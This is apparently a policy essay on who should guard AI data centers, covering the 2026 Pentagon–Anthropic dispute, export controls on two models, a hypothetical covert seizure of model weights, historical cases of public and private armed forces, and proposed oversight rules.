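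That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change Claude or shut it off once it was running on military systems.

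| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in a public statement. |
| February 27 | At 3:47 p.m., President Donald Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announces the label and bars military contractors from any business with the company. |
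| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation. |
| March 9 | Anthropic goes to court in San Francisco and Washington. |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation while it considers the case. |
| August 27 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, two to one. |
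| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The day after he signed the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing the government and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its models. She ruled that they had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before the penalty, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from unrelated business with the company. But she rejected a claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

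The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In its April decision, the court had weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as ongoing in November.

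Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Together, the two decisions so far let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but do not let it cut the company off from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business.

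Joel Thayer, a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason to replace Anthropic as a supplier, but not to punish other companies for buying from it. Anthropic warned in its October petition that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

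### Two models offline for 19 days

The second conflict began on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that limit what may go to foreigners, against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, but Anthropic turned the models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

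Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a statement reposted by Willison (2026), a software developer. The company understood the concern to be a way around safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, and described the problem as narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

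That Sunday, Hegseth celebrated by posting that his department had already kicked Anthropic "out of our building" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access on July 1. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

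The June order may have had a good reason, since a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers. But outsiders could not check the reason, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models before any judge reviewed the order.

### What guards could have added

Neither conflict involved armed people. Guards at the entrance would have mattered most for the part of the June order that covered foreign employees. Anthropic could decide for itself how to keep those employees away from the models, but public officers could have checked passports at the gate and, on their commander's instructions, turned away even researchers whose work had nothing to do with Fable 5.

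A government could also pressure a company by withdrawing the guards it provides. When New York took its soldiers away from the Indian Point nuclear plant, the plant still had its own armed guards. A developer that depended entirely on a public force would have no armed guards left. If the law also required a site to have an armed force in order to operate, the withdrawal would close the site.

Private guards would not be completely safe from this kind of pressure. Hegseth's February announcement barred any firm that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced a security firm that guards a military base to choose between that contract and working for Anthropic.

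After a few months of checking badges, officers would also know which researchers work on the most secret project, who comes in at 3 a.m., and which employees have started meeting visitors off site. Company guards learn the same things, but only the government can prosecute or deport people. An engineer who wanted to tell Congress about a secret deal between the company and the White House might be afraid to, because the officers at the door would work for the White House.

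### Soldiers in Myanmar's data centers

Before dawn on February 1, 2021, as Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders, soldiers forced their way into data centers in Yangon and other cities. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. The soldiers also cut some cables themselves, apparently without knowing what the cables did.

Days later, on February 6, Myanmar's communications ministry ordered a nationwide internet shutdown, citing the country's telecommunications law. Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of the country's largest mobile networks, at first published the orders it received, then announced in mid-February that it could no longer do so. It left Myanmar in 2022.

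The army did not need guards already stationed in the buildings, which supports the view that a public force would add little to a government's power. Ordinary private guards could not have stopped it either. But the soldiers wanted to turn machines off, which they could do with wire cutters, and the coup was becoming public anyway. Secretly copying something valuable while leaving the machines running would have taken more skill and more cooperation from the staff. The army had reportedly prepared the covert part of its plan in advance through routine access rather than a raid, when officials ordered telecommunications companies to install equipment for intercepting calls and messages.

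### Ludlow, 1914

A public force can also end up working for a company. In September 1913, coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike against several companies, the largest of which was the Rockefeller-controlled Colorado Fuel and Iron. The companies evicted the strikers, who moved into tent colonies. That October, Governor Elias Ammons sent in the state's National Guard, and many strikers welcomed the soldiers as protection against the companies' hired guards.

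The soldiers soon began to escort strikebreakers into the mines. The state was running short of money for the force, so the governor withdrew most of it in the spring of 1914. Many of the men who stayed or joined then were mine guards and other company employees in National Guard uniform. On April 20 they fought the strikers all day at the Ludlow colony, where about 1,200 people lived, and fire destroyed the tents. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a pit that families had dug under a tent for shelter. Around twenty people died in all, and no guardsman went to prison.

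The governor was in formal command throughout, but the companies gained control through hiring and the state's lack of money, which would not have shown up on an organization chart. Federal troops arrived at the end of April and disarmed both sides. They were also a public force, but they came from elsewhere and did not work for the companies.

An AI developer would have less need to place its own people in the force, because it could offer officers much better jobs when they leave. An officer who hopes to become the company's next security chief may be slow to report its lapses or to let an inspector in. That officer would also have little reason to protect an employee in trouble with both the company and the government.

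### An order to hand over the weights

Suppose a federal force of 51 officers protects a developer's data center, with ten on duty at a time. The president wants a copy of an unreleased model, without its safeguards, for a few political aides, and wants to keep this from the company, Congress and the intelligence agencies. Late one evening, a White House aide phones the officers' commander and says four technicians will arrive at 2 a.m. on a classified matter. The aide says the officers must let them in, keep employees out of one computing hall for an hour, and leave the visit out of the log.

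The technicians have no warrant, and no statute authorizes the visit. The Constitution normally requires the government to get a warrant before seizing private property from a building closed to the public. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers', but Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president might still claim emergency powers, and the legal dispute could last months.

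Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, and the owners got them back the day the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. A court could not undo the theft of model weights as completely, because nobody could prove that the thieves had kept no copy.

Copying the weights of a two-terabyte model to a portable drive takes about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. Encryption is a bigger obstacle if the company keeps the key at another site, though armed officers would make it easier to frighten employees into helping.

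### Who could refuse?

The commander is the first person who could stop the plan. Federal officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and nobody has to obey a plainly unlawful order. But an 11 p.m. order to admit technicians on classified business does not look plainly unlawful. If the force is military, the commander also knows that military courts presume orders to be lawful, so a soldier who wrongly refuses one can face a court-martial. The commander could delay the visit by asking for the order in writing or calling the agency's lawyers, but the aide could then find another commander.

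How easily a government could use guards to seize or pressure a developer depends partly on how the force is designed. A British minister would have to persuade a chief constable, while an American president can usually dismiss the head of an executive agency.

Government guards would also have less fear of prison than the company guards who considered defying a court order. The president can pardon federal crimes before any charge is filed, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. States could still bring charges under their own laws, but federal officers can defeat such charges if they reasonably believed they were doing their duty.

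A quiet theft might need only two willing officers, one at the gate and one at the hall, whereas the company executive who wanted an armed standoff at the gate needed at least six willing guards out of ten. If each officer had the same invented 20 percent chance of agreeing as those guards, there would be about a 62 percent chance that at least two of ten would agree. Among all 51 officers, about ten would agree, which is enough to fill a shift. Whoever controls the roster could put them all on duty on the same night.

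The aide would first have to find out which officers would agree. If each of the 41 officers who refused had an independent 5 percent chance of telling the company, a judge or a reporter, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88 percent. The aide would be much safer asking only people who already owe their jobs to the president. Who appoints the commander and shift leaders therefore matters more to what happens that night than any rule about refusing orders.

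Employees could also refuse. An engineer in the building could raise the alarm, and the key holders at the other site could say no. But the company's executives might agree to the plan. A developer that had just lost its government contracts, or feared another export order, might trade the weights for relief. Nobody at the gate would then see anything unusual, because both the company and the government would have approved the visit.

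### Does a government with an army need guards at the gate?

On this view, stationing a few dozen officers at a developer adds little to the power of a government that can already send troops to any address. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied wartime labor orders. Federal agents could reach most American data centers within hours and have the utility cut the power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two models taken off the market by sending a letter.

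This reply is convincing when officials are willing to act in public, since they can shut down a model or cancel a contract without guards. Guards help most when speed and secrecy matter. Photographs of Avery's removal ran across the country, whereas a shift change at a data center would attract no photographers.

| | Agents sent from outside | Officers already at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for the company | Perhaps an hour, if someone notices them coming | Probably none |
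| People who must know in advance | Dozens | Perhaps five to ten |
| What a neighbor would see | Vehicles and closed roads | An ordinary night |
| Knowledge of the building | Floor plans, if they have them | Daily practice |
| What the company could still do | Destroy the key, call a judge, tell reporters | Rely on key holders elsewhere |

Warning matters because it would let the company destroy the encryption key. If agents arrived in a convoy and the company suspected their purpose, they would probably find the weights unreadable. Officers who already work at the site every day would arouse no suspicion. Using them would also be politically easier, since nobody would have to order a deployment.

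The advantage would shrink if the government could get the weights another way. The military already runs copies of Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, and Senator Mark Warner's proposed legislation would give the National Security Agency the weights of new frontier models before release. Guards could still give the government access to models that a developer uses only internally, which most worried Forethought in its report on AI-enabled coups.

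Courts would be a weak check during a war. In April, the Washington appeals court was reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon's choices while fighting was under way, and that case concerned only purchasing. Judges might be just as cautious about a secret order to a guard force, if they learned of it. Keeping officers out of the computing halls and away from the keys would remove most of the advantage the government gets from having them on site, although they would still see everyone who comes through the gate.

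## What rules would keep either kind of force answerable?

A rule that keeps officers out of the computing halls helps only if someone outside the force can find out when officers break it and can act. Who that is depends on the arrangement. The table assumes an American site and, where the government is involved, a federal agency.

| | Company-run armed force | Government-contracted force | Public protective force | Split arrangement |
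|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the commander? | The company | The security firm, under pressure from the agency | The agency's head, who answers to the president | The company at the gate, the agency for the response |
| Who controls the budget? | The company | The agency, with money from Congress or fees | Congress, or the agency if a law lets it charge fees | Each side controls its own |
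| Can the public see records? | Only those that a regulator holds or a court releases | Those the agency holds, with security exemptions | Yes, with security exemptions | Only the agency's, with the same exemptions |
| Who hears complaints? | The company and the state licensing agency | The firm, the agency and its inspector general | The agency and its inspector general | Whoever oversees the guard concerned |
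| Who faces criminal charges? | The guard, and anyone who ordered the crime | The same people | The same people, but federal officers have some protection from state charges | The same people, under the rules for each side |
| Whom can a victim sue? | The guard and the company | The guard and the firm | Usually the government, rarely the officer | Depends on which guard did it |
| What can legislators do? | Hold hearings and change the law | Also order audits and cut the money | Also order audits and cut the money | All of these, but with less hold over the gate |
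| What happens in a labor dispute? | Guards may strike | Guards may strike | Officers may not strike, but a government shutdown can stop their pay | A strike at the gate leaves the armed response in place |

A public force is easier to inspect than a private one but harder to sue. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover a private company's files. But in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court made it almost impossible to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. Someone wrongly shot by a federal officer can usually sue the government instead, but cannot get a jury trial or punitive damages.

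Company guards have less protection in court than public officers. Their victims can sue them and their employer under ordinary state law. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court also refused to give private prison guards qualified immunity, which protects public officers unless they violate clearly established rights. The drone bill would take away much of this advantage for victims by treating company guards' actions as federal actions.

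State licensing is the main outside check on private guards. Agencies can typically investigate violations and revoke licenses, but some states leave licensing to independent boards of private citizens, many with experience in the security business, according to Georgetown Law. These boards understand the work but may be slow to punish a large firm.

Labor rights can also make a force more answerable. A union contract that requires good cause for dismissal lets a guard who was fired for refusing an improper order ask an arbitrator for the job back. The same clause also protects a guard who used too much force, so lawmakers might want to protect refusals separately.

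### The power line in Carroll County

People who live near a site, or who object to it, have no contract with the guards and may never see the rules the guards follow. No armed force at an AI site has yet had to deal with them, but a dispute over a Maryland power line shows how public officers, private guards and angry neighbors can end up confronting one another.

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 67-mile power line through rural parts of Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. Grid officials want it because demand for electricity is rising, partly from data centers. The developer, New Jersey power company PSEG, needed to survey the land to get a state permit, and sued hundreds of landowners who refused to let its surveyors in. In June 2025, federal judge Adam Abelson ordered landowners to allow the surveys.

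PSEG sent private guards with its surveyors. According to The Banner, the company told the court in August that a man had driven an ATV straight at the guards and that someone had warned surveyors they would "leave in a body bag". The company also alleged a threat of gun violence. PSEG said the county sheriff's office and the state police declined to step in because they considered the disputes civil matters.

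Carroll County's sheriff, James DeWees, also refused to let deputies accompany PSEG's staff, even off duty or at the company's expense, according to The Banner. PSEG claimed in court that the sheriffs' offices in all three counties had announced they would not enforce an order allowing the surveys, WMAR-2 News reported.

PSEG therefore asked for U.S. marshals, the federal officers who enforce court orders. Seven Republican state delegates urged President Trump to block the request, which they called a "clear overreach", according to CBS News. Abelson denied the request on September 2. The order in *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2025) cites the landowners' written promises to cooperate and the Marshals Service's limited resources. It let PSEG ask again if anyone obstructed the surveys.

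By April 2026 PSEG had permission to bring marshals onto certain properties, according to WCBM's *With survey data incomplete, timeline of the controversial transmission line*. Condon (2026) described these as only "a handful" in *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*. In July Judge Abelson held one resident in contempt for obstructing and threatening surveyors and ordered her to pay PSEG $2,000. An appeals court upheld the surveys in August, and in November opponents asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, as Willis (2026) reported in *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*.

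According to the court record, the company asked for the marshals and a judge decided on the request. The record does not support the account in Blaze Media's opinion column *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), which blames the Trump administration for the marshals and argues that it wanted to make opponents look dangerous.

The landowners would probably not have found a company force easier to challenge. As it was, they could read PSEG's request, answer it in writing, and at first defeat it. If a law had let PSEG's own guards enter the land and make arrests, nobody would have had to ask a judge about each property. The landowners could still have sued, but mostly after the guards had come and gone.

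The sheriffs complicate the case for public control. They are elected, and their refusal pleased many local voters, but PSEG had a valid court order. An elected sheriff might be just as unwilling to protect a data center that local voters hate. The marshals were less exposed to local opinion, but the landowners had no vote over them.

### Police files on critics of AI

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an information-sharing unit inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other agencies a bulletin about AI data centers. The center judged that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" the sites. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in The Intercept the following June, in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

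Some of the bulletin's evidence was worrying. Internet users had written of wanting to "burn down" data centers or visit them with explosives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026), though the newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin. Other evidence was thin, such as a Facebook meme and a reference to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The analysts expressed "medium confidence" in the threat and conceded that they had no specific information about plans to attack any site near Philadelphia.

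The main problem is that the bulletin listed ordinary political activity, which the First Amendment protects, among the signs of rising danger that police should watch for. These signs included "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts, and widespread criticism of higher electricity bills. A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, told the Inquirer that such assessments do not aim to describe lawful activity as criminal. He declined to comment on the bulletin itself or to say whether the monitoring continued.

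Police have a reason to read threats online. Four months after the bulletin, a man allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home. But a list that mixes arson with complaints about bills makes it harder to spot the arsonist and may frighten the people complaining. The practice extends beyond Philadelphia. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and similar local centers.

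Protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline at Standing Rock in North Dakota peaked in 2016. The pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, hired TigerSwan, a security company led by a former commander in the Army's Delta Force. The Intercept (2022) reported that TigerSwan described the protesters in internal documents as "an ideologically driven insurgency", and that its staff watched them from the air, monitored their communications, infiltrated activist circles and coordinated with police.

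The public learned of this through leaked documents and The Intercept's reporting. Thousands more files came out because North Dakota's licensing board sued TigerSwan in 2017 for working without a license and obtained them during the case. Energy Transfer claimed that about 16,000 of them were confidential. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were government records because the board had received them, according to Justia's summary of *Energy Transfer, et al. v. ND Private Investigative and Security Bd*. If TigerSwan had held a license, the board would not have brought this case, and the files might have stayed private. The state had sought a $2 million fine but settled for $175,000, according to The Intercept (2023).

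A company force that kept files on critics would be harder to challenge than the Philadelphia police, because the First Amendment restricts governments and generally not companies. A critic would need some other legal claim, such as trespass or illegal wiretapping. Critics of the Philadelphia police can also go to the city council. In April 2026, council members used a budget hearing to get an annual report on police drone flights (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Philly police to produce annual report for city officials on drone use*, 2026). An AI developer has no budget hearing where local politicians could request such a report.

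Moving security work between police and companies can weaken the checks on both. Sledge and Biddle noted that Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Rules for both public and private forces should therefore cover what information they may collect and whom they may share it with, including each other.

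### Limits on place, numbers and weapons

Limiting company guards' powers to the site would prevent most of what the Coal and Iron Police did, since guards would have no authority in streets and homes. It would also keep a developer's guards off land that the company only wants to survey. The limit is weaker if the law draws the site boundary broadly. When Maryland let Johns Hopkins University, a private university in Baltimore, create its own police force, it defined the campus to include adjacent streets, sidewalks and parking facilities, according to Vote Smart's *Establishes a University Police Department at Johns Hopkins University*. A news report reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union, describes many protesters objecting to that reach.

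A boundary would also weaken security, since company guards would lack the five-kilometer zone that Britain's nuclear police have. They could instead report what they see outside the fence to local police. Online monitoring needs a separate limit, because a boundary on the ground doesn't restrict it.

Caps on numbers and weapons would keep a site force too weak to resist the state for long. The Hopkins law limited its force to 100 officers, which one supporter said was small enough for a single commander to control, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2019). For a data center with 51 responders, a cap of 60 would leave some room. But a developer with thirty such sites could still have 1,800 armed guards, so the law would also need a company-wide cap. Because a company could get around a cap on people by arming robots, the law would also have to ban weapons that fire without a human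 decision, or count each armed machine against the cap.

If the government owned a private force's weapons, it could more easily disarm the force if it lost its permit. An agency could keep a list of serial numbers, inspect the armory, and collect the weapons on the day the permit ended. Ownership would matter much less during a standoff, because a guard can fire a government rifle as easily as a company one. The company might also buy its own guns under ordinary state law unless the permit forbade it. And the government could take its weapons back to punish a developer in an unrelated dispute, much as it could withdraw its own officers.

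### Payment without command

Britain's nuclear companies pay for a force they do not command. Oil pipelines offer the best recent American evidence on whether separating funding from command works.

In 2020 Minnesota regulators let the Canadian company Enbridge replace its Line 3 pipeline on condition that it pay for policing the protests, through an account that the state managed, according to Grist. Agencies sent invoices, and the account eventually paid $8.6 million to 97 of them. Simon, Kim and colleagues (2021) found from public records that more than $2 million had gone to police wages by late 2021, for services that included "protecting the construction workers and equipment".

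Enbridge did not command any of these officers, but an agency could collect more money by doing more pipeline policing. Prosecutors filed 967 criminal cases over the protests. Several defendants argued that the account that paid the agencies had biased the police against them and violated their right to a fair process. The number of cases does not prove bias, because large protests would produce many arrests anyway.

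A court also ruled that Hubbard County's blockade of a protest camp was illegal. A lawyer for the protesters' side, quoted by the Center for Protest Law & Litigation, said the account encouraged such conduct, but that is an advocate's explanation. At least one Minnesota sheriff chose not to send invoices.

In early 2026 two Wisconsin counties approved a looser reimbursement agreement for another Enbridge pipeline, while a third rejected it, according to Grist. The agreement sets no cap on reimbursement and treats messages about it as highly confidential. The Wisconsin Counties Association, which a judge has ruled is not subject to public records requests, appoints the manager of the reimbursement account. Enbridge would pay for helmets and patrols but not for firearms, tasers or recording devices, which apparently excludes cameras that could show how officers behaved.

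County officials replied that local police are better than private security at a protest and that taxpayers should not pay for policing a company's project. Both points are fair and could apply to an AI data center. A fixed annual charge would suit a data center better than invoices because the police would get the same money however many protesters they arrested. The company could pay it to the treasury, which would publish the amount. Officers might still hope for a job with the company later, unless the law made them wait a few years before taking one.

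### A board with outsiders on it

A mixed oversight board gives neighbors and employees somewhere to complain other than the company or the agency. Johns Hopkins University has one of the most developed boards for a private employer's police. The board's 15 members include students, faculty, staff and residents of nearby neighborhoods. The force also falls under Baltimore's own Civilian Review Board, so residents do not have to rely on a body linked to the university. The statute also covers reports, access to information and evaluation by legislative staff, according to Justia's *Police Department of the Johns Hopkins University* (2019).

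The Hopkins board's record is less encouraging. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the university suspended its plans for the force for at least two years. Two months later it suspended the board too, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2021). The board is meant to review policies and crime figures, and the university selected seven members in one round. The university could suspend its own oversight body, which did little harm while there was no force to oversee but would be dangerous at a working site.

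An oversight board for an AI site would need the power to demand documents and video, and members whom neither the company nor the guarding agency could choose or remove. Some members would need security clearances to see the defense plan. Since the government grants clearances, it could keep out a troublesome member by refusing a clearance. The law could set a deadline for each clearance decision and let a judge review refusals.

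### Reports and expiry dates

Published reports on every use of force would let outsiders notice a pattern, such as guards who repeatedly detain reporters. They would also discourage misuse, because guards would know that someone will read the account. Most sites would have few incidents, so the reports should include drawn weapons, detentions, drones brought down and officials delayed at the gate.

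People who report on their own security force may have reason to hide its failures. Contractors' self-assessments helped the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant earn high ratings before the 2012 break-in. An outside body should therefore receive video of any incident within a day or two, before anyone has written the official report. Security staff could still black out details of the building, but the law could forbid them to conceal that an incident happened.

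An automatic expiry date means a force's supporters must persuade legislators to keep it, rather than its opponents having to persuade them to end it. Pennsylvania's company police lasted 65 years partly because a governor had to act to end them. In January 2021, Maryland legislators heard a bill to repeal the Hopkins law. The bill's supporters had to persuade a majority, and the force later went ahead. If the law had expired that year, the university would have had to persuade a majority to renew it.

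Legislators can make renewal routine by attaching it to a large bill that nobody wants to defeat. Companies would also lobby for renewal, as they could under the drone bill. An attacker could also learn from the expiry date when a site might lose its guards, so the law should allow several months to replace them.

### When guards doubt an order

A written procedure for disputed orders would help guards whom an executive tells to keep marshals out, and a commander whom a White House aide tells to admit technicians at 2 a.m. Abelson's order in Maryland includes a small example for civil disputes. If PSEG reported obstruction again, landowners had three business days to answer and the company had three more to reply, though six business days would be far too long at a data center.

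A faster version might work like this:

1. The person giving the order puts it in writing, with a name and the law or warrant behind it.
2. The commander confirms it through a telephone number that the force already holds, since an impostor could supply a false one.
3. If the commander still has doubts, or the company objects, a judge hears both sides by phone that night.
4. Until the judge decides, the company may lock the model weights, but nobody may copy or erase them.

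Officers with a confirmed court order should enter at once, while the company contests it in court. Waiting would reward the company for refusing. Officers whose order is not backed by a warrant or a court should wait unless someone's life is in danger.

The procedure would spare an honest commander from having to choose alone between obeying and being fired, but it would not stop one who is already loyal to the person giving the order. An official could also claim an emergency or say that the matter is too secret for a judge. The procedure should therefore alert the company's key holder at another site, who can notice that the form is missing.

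Federal judges normally decide only real disputes between opposing sides, so Congress would have to give the company a right to object. Without that right, a commander with a private worry could take it only to the agency's lawyers or its inspector general.

### Rating the four arrangements

The ratings below are the author's judgment. Each arrangement is rated weak, fair or good, first without the eight safeguards and then with all of them working.

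| Measure | Arrangement | Without | With | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | Company-run armed force | Good | Good | The guards are on site, and the safeguards do not delay them in an attack |
| | Government-contracted force | Good | Good | The guards are on site, though a strike could leave a gap |
| | Public protective force | Good | Good | Officers stationed on site can arrive as fast as private guards |
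| | Split arrangement | Fair | Fair | Responders may wait at a nearby station and depend on the company's alarms |
| Resistance to company misuse | Company-run armed force | Weak | Fair | The company chooses and directs the guards; limits and reports would restrain it |
| | Government-contracted force | Fair | Good | The agency sets the rules, but the firm may want other work from the developer; an outside board could expose favors |
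| | Public protective force | Fair | Good | Company money may influence officers; a fixed charge would remove most of that influence |
| | Split arrangement | Fair | Good | Company guards have only ordinary powers but can still harass staff or delay officials; the board would hear complaints |
| Resistance to government misuse | Company-run armed force | Good | Fair | The government has nobody inside; owning the weapons and renewing the permit would give it more leverage |
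| | Government-contracted force | Weak | Fair | The agency directs the guards and can replace the firm; a written procedure would expose improper orders |
| | Public protective force | Weak | Fair | Officers answer to the government that might misuse them; the same procedure would give them grounds to refuse |
| | Split arrangement | Fair | Good | Company guards can see what officers do; the procedure would let the company object before anything happens |

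Only the company-run force gets worse on any measure, largely because the government owns the weapons. A legislature more worried about the government than about the developer might therefore leave out that safeguard and rely on an armory inspection.

The speed ratings assume a rural site with ten armed people on duty. In a city with a large police department, the split arrangement might earn a good rating, and a permanent armed force might be unnecessary. The least certain rating is for how well a public force without safeguards would resist misuse by the company. Britain's nuclear police would justify a better rating, but the mine guards who wore National Guard uniforms at Ludlow would justify a worse one.
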